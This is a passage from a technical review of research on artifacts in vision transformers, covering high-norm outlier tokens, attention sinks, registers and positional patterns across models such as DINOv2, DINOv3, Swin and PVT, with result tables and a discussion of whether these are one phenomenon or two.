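In March 2026, Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the claims of Darcet and colleagues on more models, including PVT and Swin, two hierarchical transformers that merge patches into a coarser grid in deeper layers.

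| Claim from 2023 | Where it held | Where it failed or needed changing |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts are high-norm tokens | Giant DINOv2 | DINOv2-L has artifacts in its attention maps at ordinary norms |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | Giant DINOv2, the largest DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models | Small models such as DeiT-III-S and OpenCLIP-B have them too |
| High-norm tokens fall on redundant patches | Giant DINOv2, DeiT-III-M, OpenCLIP-B | No such tendency in PVT-b2, and only a slight one in Swin-S |
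| They lose local information and hold global information | Giant DINOv2 and, for most measures, DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B | PVT-b2 and Swin-S |
| Registers remove artifacts without lowering accuracy | DINOv2, where accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher with registers | Untested elsewhere for lack of public models |

The team defined outliers as the 2 percent of tokens with the highest norms in each model. This rule also selects tokens in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, so that model can serve as a control. Each cell in the table below gives the result for normal tokens, then for high-norm tokens.

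| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy in predicting position | Pixel reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 55.6 / 57.0 | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 |
| DINOv2-G | 50.0 / 68.3 | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 |
| DeiT-III-M | 69.2 / 79.0 | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 / 76.2 | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 |

As expected, high-norm tokens in DINOv2-S are hardly better than other tokens for classification. But they are noticeably worse for predicting position and reconstructing pixels, so a small loss of local information is not specific to outliers. The highest-norm tokens in this model are not on redundant patches, and their patches may simply be harder to reconstruct. The losses in the giant model are far larger, so the 2023 finding still holds there after this control.

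The perfect position score for PVT-b2 could mean that its high-norm tokens store coordinates, or that they always fall on the same spot, which would let a predictor give the same answer every time. Either way, outliers in hierarchical models seem to behave so differently that results from plain vision transformers do not apply to them.

### What decides where an outlier lands

In the giant DINOv2 model, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas. But redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because a photograph of a clear sky has hundreds of similar patches and only a few become outliers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports two or three such tokens per image, and a larger pool of dormant tokens that could take on the same role. If many patches are nearly interchangeable, small differences between them may determine which become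 outliers.

The location is much easier to explain in language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed almost every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary at the start of the input. In all seven models they tested, more than 98 percent of these tokens developed massive activations there. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. For the first token, the attention block therefore reduces to the same linear map in every prompt. This map steers the token towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves.

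Patches in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image, so this explanation does not apply to them directly. But a patch of sky that attends mainly to other patches of sky would get back roughly its own value vector, much as if it had attended only to itself. That could explain why outliers tend to appear in uniform areas, and why SINDER predicted their direction well even though it assumes the model receives only one token. A direct test of this conjecture would be to change how uniform a patch's surroundings are and check whether the outlier moves.

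### How position reaches the features

Position artifacts may come from different components, depending on whether a model receives position at the input or in every attention layer. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues compared four models with learned absolute embeddings and four with rotary embeddings in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (October 2026). They shuffled the patch contents after the patch embedding but left the positional signals in place. If tokens that were close on the grid still had similar vectors, that similarity had to come from position.

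In the absolute models, this spatial structure was present from the first block. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations entering block 2, counting from 0, and found that about 20 of its 3,840 features each responded to a band of rows or columns, together forming a coordinate system. In a label-trained base-size model, zeroing these features lowered a linear model's accuracy at predicting a token's exact position from 99.7 to 22.9 percent, while zeroing the same number of random features left it at 99.1 percent. The spatial structure did not return in later blocks, since these models add position only at the input.

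The features hold only part of the position information. Adding back the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct restored accuracy to between 57 and 93 percent, depending on the model.

Rotary models had no comparable features. Their spatial structure started near zero and grew over the first few blocks. When the rotations were switched off in only the first six blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50 to 71 percent of the missing structure. An early repair of DINOv3 would therefore have to account for later layers that add positional information back.

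A rotary model needs a fixed reference point to work out absolute position from relative positions, and the image border seems to provide it. At block 4, linear models identified a patch's row or column with 95 to 100 percent accuracy at the border, but only 14 to 56 percent in the interior. Accuracy at the border was still 72 to 91 percent with attention to the CLS token and registers blocked. This helps explain how DINOv3 can produce a ramp across the whole image.

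The models also use positional information. In three models with absolute position encodings, exchanging positional features between patches of the same image gave the patches wrong coordinates. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than exchanging them with the patch at the same position in another image, which left the coordinates correct. Removing positional information at its source is therefore riskier than correcting the final features.

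The experiments do not explain why some models have visible artifacts and others don't. The original DINO, one of the absolute models, has these positional features even though its maps look clean. The study did not include DINOv2. Affected and clean models probably differ in how much of the variation between patches is still due to position at the output. The patch-level loss that Lin and colleagues studied is the best-supported explanation for that difference.

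### Background patches that resemble the whole image

Shi and colleagues try to explain why training produces artifacts with an account that does not start from high norms, which they call lazy aggregation. In this account, a label or caption describes the whole image but not where the object is. Because background patches are plentiful and attention can carry the object's content into any of them, training reaches an easy solution in which background tokens come to resemble the CLS token.

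The first evidence comes from a base-size model trained on ImageNet labels. The patches whose tokens were most similar to the CLS token were mostly background. Masking up to 70 percent of the image, starting with these patches, did not lower accuracy. Masking the least similar patches instead lowered it by up to 60 percent. Since the background patches themselves did not help to identify the object, their tokens must have resembled the CLS token because they had absorbed content from elsewhere.

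The masking test supports only part of this account. It shows that those background tokens receive global information about the image, but not that the model needs them to store it. If the model did need them, removing them should have hurt performance unless other tokens could take over.

The team then trained with larger patches, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10 percent, or with attention restricted to small windows. The last column gives the share of images in which the token most similar to the CLS token lay inside the object's box.

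| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Best match inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Base size, 16-pixel patches | 62 | 44 |
| Base size, 28-pixel patches | 55 | 52 |
| Small size, global attention | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Small size, windows in four layers | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| Small size, windows in all layers | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Both changes had the predicted effect, but the large improvements came with much lower accuracy, so the models differ in more than how far they spread content. The comparison with windows in four layers is easier to interpret because accuracy hardly changed, but the improvement was only two points.

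Shi and colleagues also retrained models with a new way of forming the CLS token. For each entry of the vector, it averages only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths each patch token along its entries. Trained registers had removed only the high norms. The new method removed them too, and it raised the share of best matches inside the box from 42.7 to 55.1 percent in the label-trained model and from 44.5 to 69.7 percent in DINO.

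Lazy aggregation explains less well why some vectors develop high norms. DINO has global attention and a loss on the whole image but no high-norm outliers, so something else must determine whether a token that has absorbed global content also develops a high norm.

The severity of outliers depends on the starting weights as well as on the data and the loss. *Procedural Core* (2026) compares a model trained from a default initialization with one trained from a structured set of weights. The structured initialization reduced the share of high-norm tokens from 2.20 to 1.39 percent and the peak share of attention they received from 50.4 to 17.7 percent. Shuffling the initial query and key weights preserved the effect, and the paper attributes much of it to the value and output weights.

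### Why a model would need an attention sink

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on what attention has to do. It distinguishes two uses of a sink in vision transformers. In a no-op, a head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero. In what the paper calls broadcasting, a head uses a sink with an ordinary value vector to add the same update to every token.

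Both uses appeared in the giant DINOv2. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and contributed nearly the same vector to all tokens. The version with trained registers also had both kinds of sink, mostly on the registers.

To test whether the model needs these functions, the team trained new large models for 50 epochs. In one model, a gate let each head scale down its own output. Sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate path for shared information reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53. Removing one reason for sinks can evidently encourage sinks of another kind, although the low baseline counts suggest that this training recipe produces few sinks anyway.

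A model can need an attention sink without needing a long vector. The clearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter language models with different kinds of normalization and measured the largest activation and how often attention formed sinks.

| Language model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normalization before each block | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
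| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Elementwise function instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The extreme activations nearly vanished while the sinks remained, and the models predicted text about equally well. With standard normalization, a few huge entries turn a token into nearly the same vector in every prompt, which makes the token easy to pick out with attention. Other designs achieve the same result without huge entries. Vision transformers also normalize before each block, so their outliers may have a similar explanation, but these experiments did not test that.

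Trial runs for DINOv3 suggest that an attention sink alone is not enough to remove artifacts. Siméoni and colleagues added a learned key and value to each attention layer, which made high-norm patches less common but did not eliminate them, whereas registers did. Unlike a fixed key and value, a register changes from layer to layer and can gather information, so DINO-style training may reward storing information as well as having a sink. In OpenCLIP, however, fixed keys and values were enough for classification.

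### Whether outliers hold global information

Darcet and colleagues say outliers hold global information, the SINDER team says they hold almost none, and Varma and colleagues say they hold mainly texture. Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that the model uses whatever information a classifier can read from a token.

Fesser and colleagues tested how the model uses sinks by replacing their value vectors. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero changed the final patch features substantially. Substituting the value from a sink in another image changed them much less than substituting the value of an ordinary token. In the heads they tested, these sinks therefore broadcast largely the same value for every image. An outlier can thus have a large constant part that the model uses and a smaller image-specific part that a classifier can use. Both the nearly parallel directions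 and the good classification scores are consistent with this.

Two studies from October 2026 examined what trained registers contain. Varma and colleagues found that register features mostly represented objects and other high-level concepts. Removing the five most active features lowered the similarity of the model's representation by 48.17 percent, far more than the same removal did for high-norm patches. But removing the five least active features lowered it by 47.05 percent, so the meaning of the features can hardly explain the damage. The autoencoder also reconstructed register tokens poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, and that error alone may have disrupted the model.

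In a further, more informative test, the same team replaced registers with their means. Replacing one of the four barely changed the representation, but replacing a second reduced the similarity to about 0.5, and outlier-like signals reappeared in the attention maps. This looks more like a loss of capacity than a loss of particular content.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, reached a different view of registers by decoding them into images. A decoder that received only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and the layout. Adding the registers to a decoder that received all the patches lowered the average pixel error for DINOv2 by 3.28 percent on ImageNet. When they combined an image's original patches with registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the decoded image moved about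 halfway towards that of the copy.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Drexlin and colleagues mostly measured what registers add when the patches are already available. Patches describe objects well, so any object information in the registers would add little to them. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a similar overlap in classification, where adding registers to the CLS token and the average patch changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. But a classifier can usually identify the main object from a single register, so registers hold information about objects as well as appearance.

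Neither study establishes what outliers contain, because Drexlin and colleagues did not examine them and Varma and colleagues used DINOv2-S, which has none. In the giant DINOv2, classifiers get more information about the image from outliers than from ordinary patches, so the claim that outliers contain almost no information is too strong. It is still unknown whether the model depends on this information. A good test would be to replace whole outlier tokens in that model with averages from other images, then measure classification and segmentation.

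### One phenomenon or two

The best argument that the two kinds of artifact are one phenomenon is that registers affect both. In noise tests by Lin and colleagues, DINOv2-L had a weaker recurring pattern when trained with registers. Mannes and colleagues found that DINOv3's registers account for about four fifths of the spatial structure at block 4, so tokens that absorb outliers can also help build positional structure. Both artifacts also consist largely of vectors that the model adds in much the same way to every image. They may both persist through pretraining because the loss depends little on the directions they occupy.

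However, registers also weaken the recurring pattern in the small and base DINOv2 models, which have no high-norm outliers. The registers' effect on position therefore cannot depend on removing outliers. Darcet and colleagues also found that ordinary patches held similar amounts of local information, including their position, with and without registers.

High-norm outliers and position patterns each occur without the other, which strengthens the case that they are separate phenomena. DINOv3 has registers and no high-norm outliers, yet its position pattern is among the strongest. OpenCLIP has prominent outliers, but features in CLIP-type models are only weakly linked to position. The mechanisms also differ, since a few MLP neurons create outliers on a few tokens, while positional embeddings or rotations affect every patch. Training with a patch-level loss keeps position patterns strong, but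 outliers also arise without one, in models trained only with labels or captions.

Outliers and position artifacts are therefore best treated as two phenomena, though training may fail to remove both for the same reason. There may also be more than two phenomena. The background tokens that resemble the CLS token in DINO have ordinary norms, as do the patches that draw extreme attention in DINOv2-L. Neither group fits the definition of an outlier token, and no experiment has yet shown that they share a cause with the outliers.
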